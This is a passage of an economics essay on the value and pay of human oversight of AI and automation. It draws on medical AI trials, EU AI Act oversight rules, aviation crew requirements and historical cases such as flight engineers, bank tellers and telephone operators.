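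The results of a recent trial are more favorable to specialists. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) had nine general cardiologists assess 107 patients who might have an inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one with a language model's help and one without. Subspecialists who didn't know which assessments had used the model found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of those made with it and 24.3% of those made without it.

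The cardiologists also caught some of the model's errors. In one case it reported a heart muscle abnormality that wasn't in the scan report, and it corrected itself when the cardiologist questioned it. Nobody knows how many fabrications the cardiologists missed. Comparing cardiologists with and without the model also can't show how much they improved on the model's own answers, which an employer would need to know to decide whether to keep paying them.

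### Expert review of a few cases

Breast screening in Britain shows what happens when experts see only the doubtful cases. Two people usually read each mammogram, and if they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where more readers decide whether to recall the woman for tests. Some centres send every recall to arbitration. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with AI, using past mammograms from about 45,600 women, and had 22 readers arbitrate in pairs.

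The arbitrators were very good at dismissing false alarms. They raised the share of women without cancer who would have avoided a recall from 88.2% to 96.8%, a difference of roughly 3,900 women. But they also overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. In 80 of those cases, doctors had originally found the cancer only later, between screenings or at the next one. The arbitrators had some reason to doubt the AI, which had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases that the researchers could check.

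These experts mostly dismissed false alarms, which the formula for V leaves out. If an unnecessary recall costs $300 in tests and worry, they saved nearly $1.2 million over 5,283 cases, or about $220 per case. But they also dismissed about 117 cancers that either the AI or the human reader had flagged. If those delayed diagnoses cost more than about $10,000 each, the experts did more harm than good. Whether they cost that much depends on how many of the cancers further tests would have confirmed.

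Arbitration also shows how AI can move demand from routine checks to expert ones. In the study by Warren and colleagues, AI cut the number of routine human readings by 46% and raised the number of arbitrations by 53%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found almost the same fall in routine readings and a 60% rise in arbitrations. Total reading time still fell by 32%. Such a system would create more work for senior readers but less paid work overall.

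Keeping people's judgements independent of the AI's seems worthwhile. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* found that combining separate diagnoses from physicians and language models gave better results than either alone. In the GEMINI study of breast screening, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the ordinary readers did not see the AI's opinion. Two or three senior readers then looked again at any mammogram that the AI had flagged and the ordinary readers had passed. This directs the experts to particular images, so they don't have to stay alert through thousands of normal ones.

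### What the catch rates do to the value of a check

Under the formula, the expected loss, p × L, must be at least 1 ÷ q dollars for each dollar spent on checking. The last row of the table comes from an older test in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, where senior radiologists looked for errors researchers had planted in written reports.

| Who checked what | Errors caught | Expected loss per item that justifies $1 of checking |
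|---|---|---|
| Testers approving commands, after 50 or more prompts (Anthropic) | 5% | $20.00 |
| Testers approving commands, overall (Anthropic) | 13.6% | $7.35 |
| Beginners reviewing code (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 17% | $6.00 |
| Advanced programmers reviewing code (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 57% | $1.75 |
| Non-programmers approving everyday actions (Yan) | 60% | $1.68 |
| Senior radiologists checking reports (*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*) | 89% | $1.12 |

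The tasks differ too much to rank the people, and planted errors are probably more frequent than errors in real work, which makes it easier to stay alert. But the gap between the top and bottom rows is so wide that the same spending on checking can be well worth it or wasted.

Software also competes with people who are good at checking. In the radiology test, GPT-4, a model now several generations old, caught 82.7% of the planted errors for 3 cents a report, while the fastest human reader cost 42 cents. Senior radiologists caught 6.6 percentage points more of the errors, which justified the extra 39 cents only if the expected loss on a report was above about $6. That threshold is easy to meet in medicine but hard to meet in most office work.

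When failure is costly, a human check can be worth paying for even if it catches few errors. The human check on an X-ray that software had called normal was worth about $620 if the radiologist caught half of the misses. If she caught only 5%, as the tired testers did, it would still be worth about $54 after Medicare's fee, so a hospital that counted the patient's whole loss would keep paying her. Continued demand for oversight is therefore weak evidence that the overseers catch much. But a radiologist who caught only 5% would become redundant sooner, once the software missed fewer than about one tumour in 3,000 scans instead of one in 30,000.

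## Rules that require a responsible human

By the arithmetic so far, a buyer stops paying for a check once the machine is reliable enough. A law that requires a person to be present can keep the buyer paying after that point. Such a law creates jobs, but how well they pay depends more on whether another rule, such as a licensing requirement, limits who can take them.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

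The European Union's AI Act is probably the broadest law of this type. Its human oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people's credit, and AI in many medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot when it misbehaves, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. The Commission's *Article 26* adds that whoever uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

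These duties don't require a human to check every result. Oversight only has to be "commensurate with the risks", so a hospital might comply by having a radiologist review a sample of the X-rays that software labels normal and switch the software off if the sample reveals problems. Neither article sets a share of errors that overseers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) concludes that "effective" oversight is still hard to define and that testing for it will be complicated.

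Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a station's cameras against a watch list. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If a system produced 100 matches a day and each person took three minutes to check a match, the checks would take ten hours of staff time a day. But European or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, the most likely users, if they consider two checks disproportionate.

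Most of this isn't in force yet. Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026 to systems used for purposes such as hiring and credit. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved that date to December 2, 2027, and set August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The regulation also weakened firms' duty to ensure that staff understand AI, and now only requires firms to take measures to support staff in learning about it.

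Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. ChestLink, which signs off normal X-rays without a radiologist, could therefore remain exempt from Article 14 at a private clinic for years.

The rule gives firms a reason to appoint an overseer regardless of how many errors she catches. Suppose a firm thinks it has a 1% chance each year of a €1 million fine if nobody is in charge of its AI. Appointing someone is then worth €10,000 a year to the firm. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that firms tend to point to an organisation chart and assume that this is enough. The job needs no licence, so a firm can add it to an existing manager's duties, and Article 14 will probably create many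 more responsibilities than well-paid posts.

### The second pilot

Aviation rules require both a minimum number of people and a licence that takes years to earn. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Europe currently requires two pilots at the controls on commercial flights in any jet or any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

The cost of failure largely explains why airliners have a second pilot and Waymo's taxis have no safety driver. Suppose an airliner crash costs $2 billion, or 200 lives at $10 million each, and the second pilot costs $300 an hour. She is worth her pay if she prevents one crash every 6.7 million hours. A safety driver in a Waymo car, at $25 an hour, would have to prevent a $10 million crash every 400,000 hours. The second pilot costs 12 times as much per hour, but the crash she might prevent costs 200 times as much.

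Aircraft manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. A research project managed by EASA concluded that, with today's cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this was as safe as having two pilots at the controls. A lone pilot might fall asleep or become ill without anyone noticing, and would have nobody to cross-check decisions. The resting pilot might be groggy when woken. Toilet breaks would also be a problem.

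EASA requires safety at least equal to today's, however much an airline would save, so its standard can keep the second pilot in place after the formula for V would have removed her. EASA hasn't quite found that one pilot is dangerous. The evidence to meet its standard is also hard to collect. To show with 95% confidence that lone-pilot cruising causes fewer than one crash every five million hours, airlines would need about 15 million hours of it without a crash, and they aren't allowed to cruise with one pilot. Waymo could collect its evidence because regulators let empty cars onto the road.

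To get around this, EASA plans to develop a "smart cockpit" and test it on normal two-pilot flights. Some of its functions would monitor the pilots' alertness, so the system would oversee the pilots. Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, reported that the agency had pushed its decision back from 2027 to 2030. ALPA's *RCO Update* (2025), from the North American pilots' union, warned that the delay had not ended the pressure for smaller crews. The two-pilot rule still stood in December 2026. That month, ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* announced that the international transport workers' federation was joining the pilots' campaign because manufacturers and some airlines still wanted smaller crews. The unions have an interest in protecting jobs as well as passengers.

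For about 40 years, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relaxed a two-pilot rule for small business jets by letting specially trained pilots fly some Cessna Citations alone. It ended the exemption in September 2026, affecting roughly 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The agency had found "widespread noncompliance" with the training conditions, according to *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026). The summary published with that article adds that 13 of 14 training providers lost or failed to get their exemptions, that some records were false, and that lone pilots had twice the accident rate of two-pilot crews.

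The doubled accident rate is only rough evidence for requiring a second pilot, because owners who fly their own jets differ from professional crews in more than the number of pilots, and many of the lone pilots may have had poor training. *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026) reports that by October the FAA was open to restoring single-pilot flying if operators could show equivalent safety through extra training and perhaps changes to the aircraft.

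### Auditors for AI companies

A newer demand for human oversight applies to the companies that make the AI. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story from December 2026, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and bring in outside auditors by December 31. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January. The companies made these commitments in an accord with the White House that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, describes as nonbinding.

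The direct effect on employment is bound to be small. If each company's auditor assigned 25 people, that would be 150 jobs in total. The number of auditors needed also depends more on how many companies and models there are than on how much work the models do, so OpenAI could double its users without needing many more auditors.

The effect on pay could be larger, at least for a while, because the companies had four weeks to hire and nobody can train a new expert in the safety of advanced models in that time. But the published terms don't define who qualifies as an auditor. If general consultancies qualify, the supply is much larger and most of the extra pay due to scarcity disappears.

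Each company also picks and pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Whether concern for its reputation outweighs that incentive probably depends on whether outsiders find out about bad audits. Under the EU's July regulation, by contrast, the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may appoint independent auditors to help it monitor compliance.

### Who pays when an overseen system fails

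Liability law creates demand for human overseers even though it doesn't mention them. If software and a radiologist both miss a tumour, the patient would usually sue the radiologist and the hospital, arguing that a competent radiologist would have seen it. The hospital is generally liable for its employees' mistakes, and insurers pay most of the bill. Suing the software's maker tends to be harder, partly because the maker can reply that it sold an aid and that a doctor made the final decision. Having a person in charge therefore tends to shift the loss from the company that built the machine to the people who use it. A European directive on defective products that takes effect on December 9, 2026 explicitly covers software, which should make claims against software makers easier.

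An insurer charges roughly the loss it expects, plus its costs and a margin for uncertainty. For a new machine, that margin can be most of the price. The radiologist, for example, checks 36,000 "normal" X-rays a year, and we again assume that one miss in a hundred leads to a $500,000 payment. If the software has read only 3,000 scans without a miss, its true miss rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which would cost $180,000 a year in claims. After 90,000 scans without a miss, the highest plausible cost is about $6,000 a year.

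A radiologist who caught half of the misses would reduce the first figure by $90,000. Medicare would pay about $305,000 for her work, so the insurer's caution alone wouldn't keep her in the job.

Courts might treat a hospital more harshly when nobody looked at the scan. Suppose one miss in 50 leads to a payment when software works alone, and one in 100 when a doctor has signed off. At the miss rate in the British trial, the software would miss 90 significant findings a year. The hospital could then expect 1.8 payments a year with software alone, and 0.9 if a doctor had signed off on the same misses.

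| Who is responsible for the 36,000 scans | Expected claims per year |
|---|---|
| Nobody; the software works alone | $900,000 |
| A radiologist who signs without looking | $450,000 |
| A radiologist who catches half of the misses | $225,000 |

The radiologist's signature saves the hospital $450,000, and her checking saves another $225,000. Nobody knows the real ratio, and a court would presumably be harsher if it discovered she hadn't looked. But if courts behave at all like this, a hospital could find it worthwhile to pay a radiologist's full salary even if she did little checking.

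In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu expect guaranteeing machine work to become a business, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". A firm would sell, say, a finished tax return with a guarantee, and investors would value the firm by how well it could price and absorb rare, large losses. The paper also calls for liability laws that make firms bear those losses, since otherwise a careless firm can undercut a careful one.

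Underwriters of automated work would need human checkers, but perhaps not many, because they can estimate a machine's error rate from a sample. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, someone must check about 3,000 items without finding an error. At ten minutes each, that is 500 hours of work, whether the machine handles 100,000 items a year or ten million. The underwriter would have to repeat the check whenever the developer changed the model, which happens often. The work would therefore be steady and probably well paid, but it wouldn't grow in proportion to the machines' output.

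Underwriters also face the risk that a model used by a thousand hospitals could make the same mistake in all of them in the same week. Doctors' insurers mostly avoid this problem because a thousand radiologists make their mistakes separately, so the losses average out. Covering simultaneous losses takes a lot of capital, which would favour a few very large underwriters, or policies with low limits that leave much of the loss with the victims.

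### Accountability and blame

Supporters of these rules argue that someone who must answer for a result has a reason to check it. In Huang and colleagues' model, the worker bears the effort of checking, but the institution bears most of the loss. Requiring a named signer addresses this problem because she bears some of the loss herself. The rules also give the person harmed someone who can explain the decision and reverse it.

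However, the signer's incentive to check weakens as machines improve. Suppose checking an item takes $20 worth of effort and catches half of the errors. If 1% of items are wrong, checking is worthwhile for her only if an error she lets through would cost her at least $4,000. If 0.1% are wrong, it would have to cost her $40,000. A regulator could raise the penalties, but then people would refuse the job, demand far more pay, or reject anything slightly doubtful.

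Critics say that the person often has no real control to begin with. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares her to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots mishandled the plane, and public accounts dwelt on their errors more than on the automation that had left them with little practice at flying by hand. (There were two of them at the controls, so the case is also a reminder that a second pilot doesn't always help.)

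The clearest example is probably the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator behind the wheel, whose job was to watch for such hazards, was looking away from the road. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was careless, but Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s had already shown that people do badly at the kind of task Uber gave her.

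Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. It also argues that the promise of oversight gives agencies an excuse to adopt algorithms they shouldn't use. Green thinks an agency should first justify using an algorithm at all, and then produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes.

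The experiments on catch rates mostly support Green, although the cardiologists and expert programmers did well enough to show that his second condition can sometimes be met. The Act meets some of Elish's objections, since Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to overrule and stop the system, and the fines fall on organisations. But Article 14 doesn't limit how many decisions one overseer handles, and the authority to overrule a machine seems of little use to someone with eight seconds per case.

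A worker who knows that part of her job is to take the blame would want to be paid for it. Suppose she has a one in 500 chance each year of making a mistake that ends a career worth $1 million to her. Her expected loss is $2,000 a year, and she would want that much on top of her pay for the checking itself. A senior doctor probably knows roughly how large this risk is, but a newly hired test driver may not, and her employer has little reason to tell her.

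### Useful checks or restricted entry

Human oversight can be useful even if buyers pay for it only because a rule requires it. Judging rules by whether buyers would keep paying without them would therefore make a good deal of oversight look like job protection. A hospital that counted only its own legal bills would drop the check on a "normal" X-ray, even though the patient's potential loss makes the check well worth its price. A rule that requires a doctor's signature, as American rules do for scans, can make the hospital act as if it bore that loss.

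A fairer test is whether removing the person would increase the harm by more than the money saved, which depends on how many errors the person catches. Very few of these rules require anyone to measure that number. Planting known errors in an overseer's work, as several of the experiments did, would be a fairly cheap way to measure it.

Licences affect who may do the checking and how many people are qualified to do it. *Astronomical Pilot Pay Fuels The Move To Single Pilot Cockpits*, a post on the airline blog View from the Wing, blames high pilot pay partly on the American requirement of 1,500 flying hours, which it considers unrelated to safety. The criticism has some merit, because Congress passed the rule after a 2009 crash near Buffalo in which both pilots had more than 1,500 hours. Some minimum is clearly useful, but if it is set unnecessarily high, the extra pay that results comes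 from limiting entry to the profession.

The blog mainly argues that expensive pilots give airlines a reason to get rid of one of them, and the break-even figure supports this. If the second pilot cost $150 an hour instead of $300, she would be worth employing even if she prevented only one crash every 13.3 million hours. Restricting entry to the profession raises pilots' pay, which weakens the case for keeping the second pilot.

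If governments relaxed these rules, the effect on pay would depend on which rule they changed. If they let airlines fly with one pilot, jobs would disappear first, and thousands of licensed pilots would compete for those that remained. Because these pilots couldn't quickly move into other work that pays as well, pay could fall a long way, although union contracts would slow the fall. If governments instead made licences easier to get, the jobs would stay, and pay would fall gradually over several years as more people qualified. The overseers that Article 14 requires probably earn little pay premium, so repeal would mostly eliminate jobs.

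Pay could also change before the law does. If young people expect the second pilot to disappear around 2035, fewer will spend years and a lot of money learning to fly. Airlines would then be short of pilots while the rule still applied, and pay might peak just before it fell.

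## What earlier automation did to the people who stayed in charge

Machines have long taken over parts of jobs, so economists can study what happened to the people who kept the rest. The broadest study is *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025), which covers 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. It tests the result mentioned earlier, that pay rises and employment falls when machines take a job's easy tasks, while pay falls and employment rises when they take its hard ones.

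The model behind this result assumes that anyone who can do a hard task can also do every easier one, so an accountant could stack shelves but a shelf stacker couldn't do the accounts. A job's tasks require different levels of expertise, and whoever holds the job must do every task that machines don't, so only people who can do the hardest remaining task qualify.

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) point out that when machines take over the hard tasks, pay tends to fall even though each worker produces more, because so many newcomers qualify for the work.

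In this model, as machines take over harder tasks, each worker gets more of the hard work done and the job's pay rises. When machines take the job's last expert task, pay drops immediately to the level of jobs that anyone can do. The model also assumes that everyone who qualifies for a job does it equally well, so it can't show whether careful checkers earn more than careless ones with the same licence.

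### Measuring expertise from job descriptions

To test the model, Autor and Thompson scored how much expertise each task takes, based on the words in the task lists that the US government published for each occupation in 1977 and 2018. Specialists tend to coin short words for things they often discuss. "Elasticity" is rare and nearly always means that the subject is economics, so it signals expertise. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in writing on many subjects, so it counts for less. A task's score is the average for its words, and an occupation's score is the average for its tasks.

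They then used software to match tasks that meant the same thing in both years, to find which tasks had disappeared and which were new. File clerks, for example, no longer punched data into cards. The tasks they lost made up 13% of their 1977 list and scored 1.77 standard deviations below the job's average, so losing them raised the average by 0.23. But the clerks also gained a very easy task, typing file numbers into computers, which lowered the average by 0.28 and left the job very slightly less expert overall.

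The scores are crude. Managers' duties are often described in vague phrases such as "improve efficiency", which makes their work look easy, and among managers a higher score went with lower pay. Across all occupations, though, the scores accounted for 32% of the variation in pay in 1980 and 49% in 2018, which is a lot for a measure that doesn't take word meanings into account.

When an occupation's expertise score rose by 0.1 standard deviations over a decade, its pay rose by about 1.8% and its employment fell by about 5%, relative to other occupations. Each person who stayed earned more, but the occupation's total pay fell by about 3%.

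Autor and Thompson also tried to establish cause and effect. They calculated how each job's score would have changed if it had lost all its 1977 routine tasks, since computers mostly replace routine tasks. By this calculation, 173 occupations would have become more expert and 127 less expert. Pay rose in the first group and fell in the second, relative to other jobs. This is better evidence than a correlation because nothing that happened after 1977 could affect the prediction. Still, jobs with a lot of expert non-routine work may have gained for other reasons, such as growing demand for graduates.

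The employment half of this test is weaker, because the result appears only if the analysis leaves out four occupations that collapsed, including telephone operators. The model assumes that every job keeps some tasks that machines can't do, and those four kept very few. Changes in expertise also explain only about 4% of the variation in pay changes across occupations.

### Bookkeepers and stock clerks

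Computers took over much of the work of both bookkeeping clerks and stock clerks, and the two jobs went in opposite directions.

| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

(Pay is adjusted for inflation. Average pay across all occupations rose by roughly 25% over the period.)

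Automation took over basic bookkeeping work such as recording transactions, leaving clerks the problems that needed specialist knowledge. Stock clerks instead lost the work that had needed training, such as calculating prices and compiling inventories, and kept counting, weighing and stocking shelves.

The value of bookkeeping clerks' work rose 39% if measured by hourly pay, but fell about 5% if measured by the total that employers paid for an hour's work from everyone in the occupation. For stock clerks, hourly pay fell 13% while that total more than doubled.

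The 39% probably overstates the typical clerk's raise. If three clerks earn $9, $13 and $18 an hour and the lowest-paid one leaves, average pay rises by 16% although nobody got a raise. Autor and Thompson looked for this effect and couldn't separate it from actual raises. They also acknowledge that employment of bookkeeping clerks may have fallen because firms had all the bookkeeping they wanted, rather than because few people could do the harder work.

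When a job pays better but needs fewer people, employers can usually reduce staff by not replacing those who leave, as Thompson says in MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*. That is good for the people already in the job, but young people who would have joined it have to find other work.

Computers took over some of the checking that both groups did. Bookkeeping clerks had reconciled bank statements and looked for discrepancies, and stock clerks had checked goods against specifications. Computers could do this because someone could write down what a correct entry looked like. The clerks who did better kept work that required judgement, so their success only weakly supports the idea that people will earn more by checking machines' output.

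The study measures expertise but not how much harm a mistake could do, and a job where mistakes are dangerous can require little expertise. A talk by the same economists, *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (Autor and Thompson, 2024), opens by comparing crossing guards, who earned a median of $36,370 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earned $137,380. Both jobs exist to prevent deaths, but most adults could learn to be a crossing guard in a day or so. The comparison is imperfect because a controller's mistake could kill hundreds of people, while a crossing guard's would probably kill only one or two.

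### The third seat in the cockpit

Aviation allows a better comparison, because the same crash threatens everyone who works on a flight. Large airliners used to carry a flight engineer as well as two pilots. The engineer monitored the engines and other systems and, according to NYCAviation, moved fuel between tanks. The job was largely to oversee machines, and a mistake could contribute to a crash that killed everyone on board.

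According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Airline and Commercial Pilots*, technology took over many of the tasks flight engineers did, and new airliners no longer need a flight engineer. In this case automation eliminated the overseer's job but not the pilots' jobs.

Unions delayed the move from three cockpit crew members to two. Boeing designed its 737 for two, but the first ones in the late 1960s flew with three, partly because of the pilots' union's policy, according to ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard*. The dispute was most intense over the DC-9-80, which the US aviation regulator approved for two pilots in August 1980. President Reagan appointed three people to review the decision, and their *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) concluded that a third crew member "would not be justified in the interest of safety".

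Supporters of a third crew member argued that he could help watch for other aircraft in crowded skies, relieve overloaded pilots and help if one of them fell ill. They also thought automated systems failed more often than manufacturers admitted. Opponents replied that automation had left a third person with so little to do that he could become bored and distract the others. Pilots mostly favoured whichever arrangement they were used to.

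The safety record helped the case for two-person crews. They flew about 42% of American airline departures in 1980, and there wasn't a single fatal accident in more than four million flights that year. But if a third crew member cost $200 a flight in today's money and a crash cost $2 billion, preventing one crash in ten million flights would have been enough to pay for the third person. Roughly 1.7 million two-person flights without a fatal accident are too few to rule out a benefit of that size. The task force also had expert studies of workload and cockpit design, and its decision probably depended more on those than on any calculation of the third person's value.

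Flight engineers' prospects depended on whether they could do another job. NYCAviation distinguishes "second officers", who were pilots waiting for a flying seat, from professional flight engineers, who were often former mechanics and couldn't become pilots at the airline without a pilot's qualifications. Second officers could move up, but the professionals' jobs ended when airlines retired the old aircraft. Rich Royals, 70, one of the last at American Airlines, expected to retire after 47 years there when the airline parked its Boeing 727s in April 2002 (*As 727s retire, so do their flight engineers*, The Dallas Morning News, 2002).

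### What moved pilots' pay

Once the flight engineer was gone, two people were responsible for an aircraft that had needed three. Pilots' pay still didn't rise compared with that of other airline staff in the 1980s, as it should have if automation makes the people who remain more valuable. Using census data, Card (1996), in *Deregulation and Labor Earnings in the Airline Industry*, found that airline workers' earnings fell by about 10% relative to other workers' between 1980 and 1990, and that the fall was roughly the same for pilots and flight attendants as for managers and secretaries.

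The cause was probably deregulation. In 1978 Congress stopped letting a government board control fares and routes, and airlines began to compete on price. The smaller crew may still have brought pilots some gain that deregulation then cancelled out, but any such gain was too small to set them apart from the secretaries.

Pilots' pay depended much more on union coverage than on the danger of their mistakes. In *Wage Determination in the U.S. Airline Industry*, Hirsch (2006) compared airline workers with people of similar education, experience and skill in other industries between 1995 and 2006. Pilots covered by a union contract earned about 44% more than comparable professionals, and those without one about 1% more. Both groups needed years of training, and a mistake by either could kill passengers.

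The two groups weren't identical, because non-union pilots tended to have less experience and to fly smaller planes. Twelfth-year captains at United Airlines were due to earn about 80% more than captains with the same seniority at regional airlines, whose jets may have had as few as 50 seats. Some of that gap could be a reward for having more lives at stake. Hirsch doubts that plane size could explain so much in a competitive market, and notes that pilots at the big airlines almost never quit, which suggests that they earned more than they could elsewhere. (He had worked on evidence for United's attempt to cut pay in bankruptcy court, so he wasn't a neutral observer, but the union comparison comes from public survey data.)

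Pilots' unions are strong because a strike could bankrupt an airline, which can't fly without pilots or quickly find replacements with the right licences. Hirsch describes a cycle in which unions win large raises after good years and give some of the money back after bad ones. Aircraft mechanics had a weaker position, even though a badly repaired engine can also bring down a plane. When Northwest Airlines' mechanics went on strike in August 2005, the airline had already hired replacements and outsourced a large share of the work, and it kept flying.

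After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, even the pilots' unions had to make concessions. Fraher (2016), in *The Vulnerability of Quasi-Professional Experts*, reports that pilots took an average pay cut of 56% while working 20% more hours, and that almost 11,000 of the 50,167 pilot jobs at the major airlines were gone by 2010. The 56% probably describes the pilots who were hit hardest. Hirsch's figures show that labour costs per seat-mile at the larger airlines fell by about 30% between 2002 and 2005, partly because of job cuts.

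Fraher explains that pilots accepted so much because it was hard for them to leave. Their years of training keep other people out of the job, but flying skills are worth little outside aviation. Pay and routes depend on seniority, which a pilot loses if she changes airlines, so a captain who left a failing company might have to start again at the bottom of another one.

Pilots have since done very well. Official figures for jobs and average pay come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *1999 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*, its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2003* and its 2020 estimates. The 2025 figures come from Wagedex's *Airline Pilots, Copilots, and Flight Engineers Salary*, which reprints the Bureau's data.

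| Year | Airline pilot jobs | Average annual pay | Roughly, in 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 88,040 | $98,280 | $190,000 |
| 2003 | 79,770 | $129,880 | $228,000 |
| 2020 | 83,550 | $186,870 | $234,000 |
| 2025 | 103,560 | $288,650 | $289,000 |

The 1999 figure has a wide margin of error, and comparing 2003 with 2020 hides the cuts that Fraher describes. The rise since 2020 is clearer. Average pay grew by about 23% after inflation and the number of jobs by 24%, as happens when demand grows for workers who take a long time to train. Airline Pilot Central's *Commercial Airline Pay Reaches New Highs in 2025* attributes the pay to airline profits, union bargaining and demand for pilots. Cockpits became only slightly more automated over those five years, and a crash would have been about as serious in 2020 as in 2025.

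A licence doesn't guarantee high pay either. The number of Americans with an airline transport pilot's licence rose from 63,652 in 1980 to 141,596 in 2000, according to Infoplease's *Active Pilot Certificates Held* (2019). There were about 1.6 licence holders for each airline pilot's job in 1999, though some of them flew for other employers or had retired from the airlines. Union pilots were earning large premiums at the time, so a shortage of licences alone can't explain those premiums.

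### Control rooms

People who run power plants have supervised automatic controls for longer than almost anyone. The control system makes most of the small adjustments, while the operators start the plant up, shut it down and deal with alarms. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, nuclear reactor operators earned $122,830 a year as of May 2024, power dispatchers, who direct the flow of electricity through the grid, earned $109,620, and power plant operators earned $95,990. These were the three best-paid production occupations in the United States.

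So people can earn a good living watching machines that seldom fail. The pay differences between the three jobs are small, though, considering how much their failure costs differ. A nuclear operator earns 28% more than an ordinary plant operator. If the worst accident at a nuclear plant would cost a thousand times as much as the worst one at a gas plant, and the whole pay gap were a reward for the greater danger, each tenfold increase in failure cost would raise pay by about 9%. Some of the gap surely reflects the extra training and licence a reactor operator needs, so the danger itself adds even less.

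The high cost of failure probably does more to protect the number of jobs. American nuclear regulations set a minimum number of licensed operators for each shift, so a plant needs roughly the same crew however smoothly it runs. Employment then depends on the number of reactors. The job is secure and well paid, but the country has fewer than 100 reactors, so only a few thousand people hold it.

### Telephone operators, bank tellers and taxi drivers

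In other jobs, mistakes did little harm, people with little training could do the remaining work, or both. Telephone operators connected calls by hand until mechanical switches replaced them in more than half of the American network between 1920 and 1940. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that automation eliminated most of these jobs in the cities that adopted it. Young women who entered the workforce later were about as likely to have a job as those before them, because offices and restaurants were hiring. But former operators were more likely to be out of work or in a lower-paid occupation ten years later.

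Some operators stayed to help callers with problems, but there was no reason to pay them much. Someone who reached the wrong number could dial again, and callers needed less help as they got used to the system.

Bank tellers kept their jobs for longer. James Bessen, an economist who studied the remainder effect, has written that a typical city branch needed about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, because cash machines had taken over much of the work. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them in cities. By that arithmetic, the number of tellers in city branches fell by only about 7%. It fell much further later, once customers could bank by phone and needed fewer branches.

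Tellers' pay stayed low throughout. After cash machines arrived, tellers spent more time dealing with customers and selling the bank's products. That work takes some skill but no qualification that would keep other applicants out. Autor and Thompson classed every task on the 1977 list for tellers as routine, so they had to leave the job out of their routine-task test.

Taxi drivers' experience suggests that the danger of mistakes isn't enough to keep pay high. A driver's mistake can kill, and it was just as dangerous after satellite navigation as before, but drivers no longer needed to know the streets. Thompson, in the MIT Sloan article, says the result was lower wages and many more drivers. Navigation wasn't the only cause, because ride-hailing apps arrived at about the same time and let drivers avoid the limits that many cities place on the number of taxis. But both changes lowered pay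 by letting more people do the job.

### What predicts pay

| Job | What machines took over | Harm from a mistake | Number of jobs | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerks, 1980–2018 | Recording and reconciling | Usually small | Down 31% | Up 39% |
| Stock clerks, 1980–2018 | Pricing and inventories | Usually small | Up 175% | Down 13% |
| Flight engineers | Monitoring engines and fuel | Up to hundreds of deaths | Almost all gone | Lost with the job |
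| Airline pilots, 1999–2025 | Much of the flying and monitoring | Up to hundreds of deaths | Up 18% | Up about 50%, with deep cuts in between |
| Nuclear reactor operators | Routine control of the plant | Possibly a whole region | Depends on the number of reactors | $122,830 in 2024 |
| Telephone operators | Connecting calls | Very small | Mostly gone | Many moved to lower-paid work |
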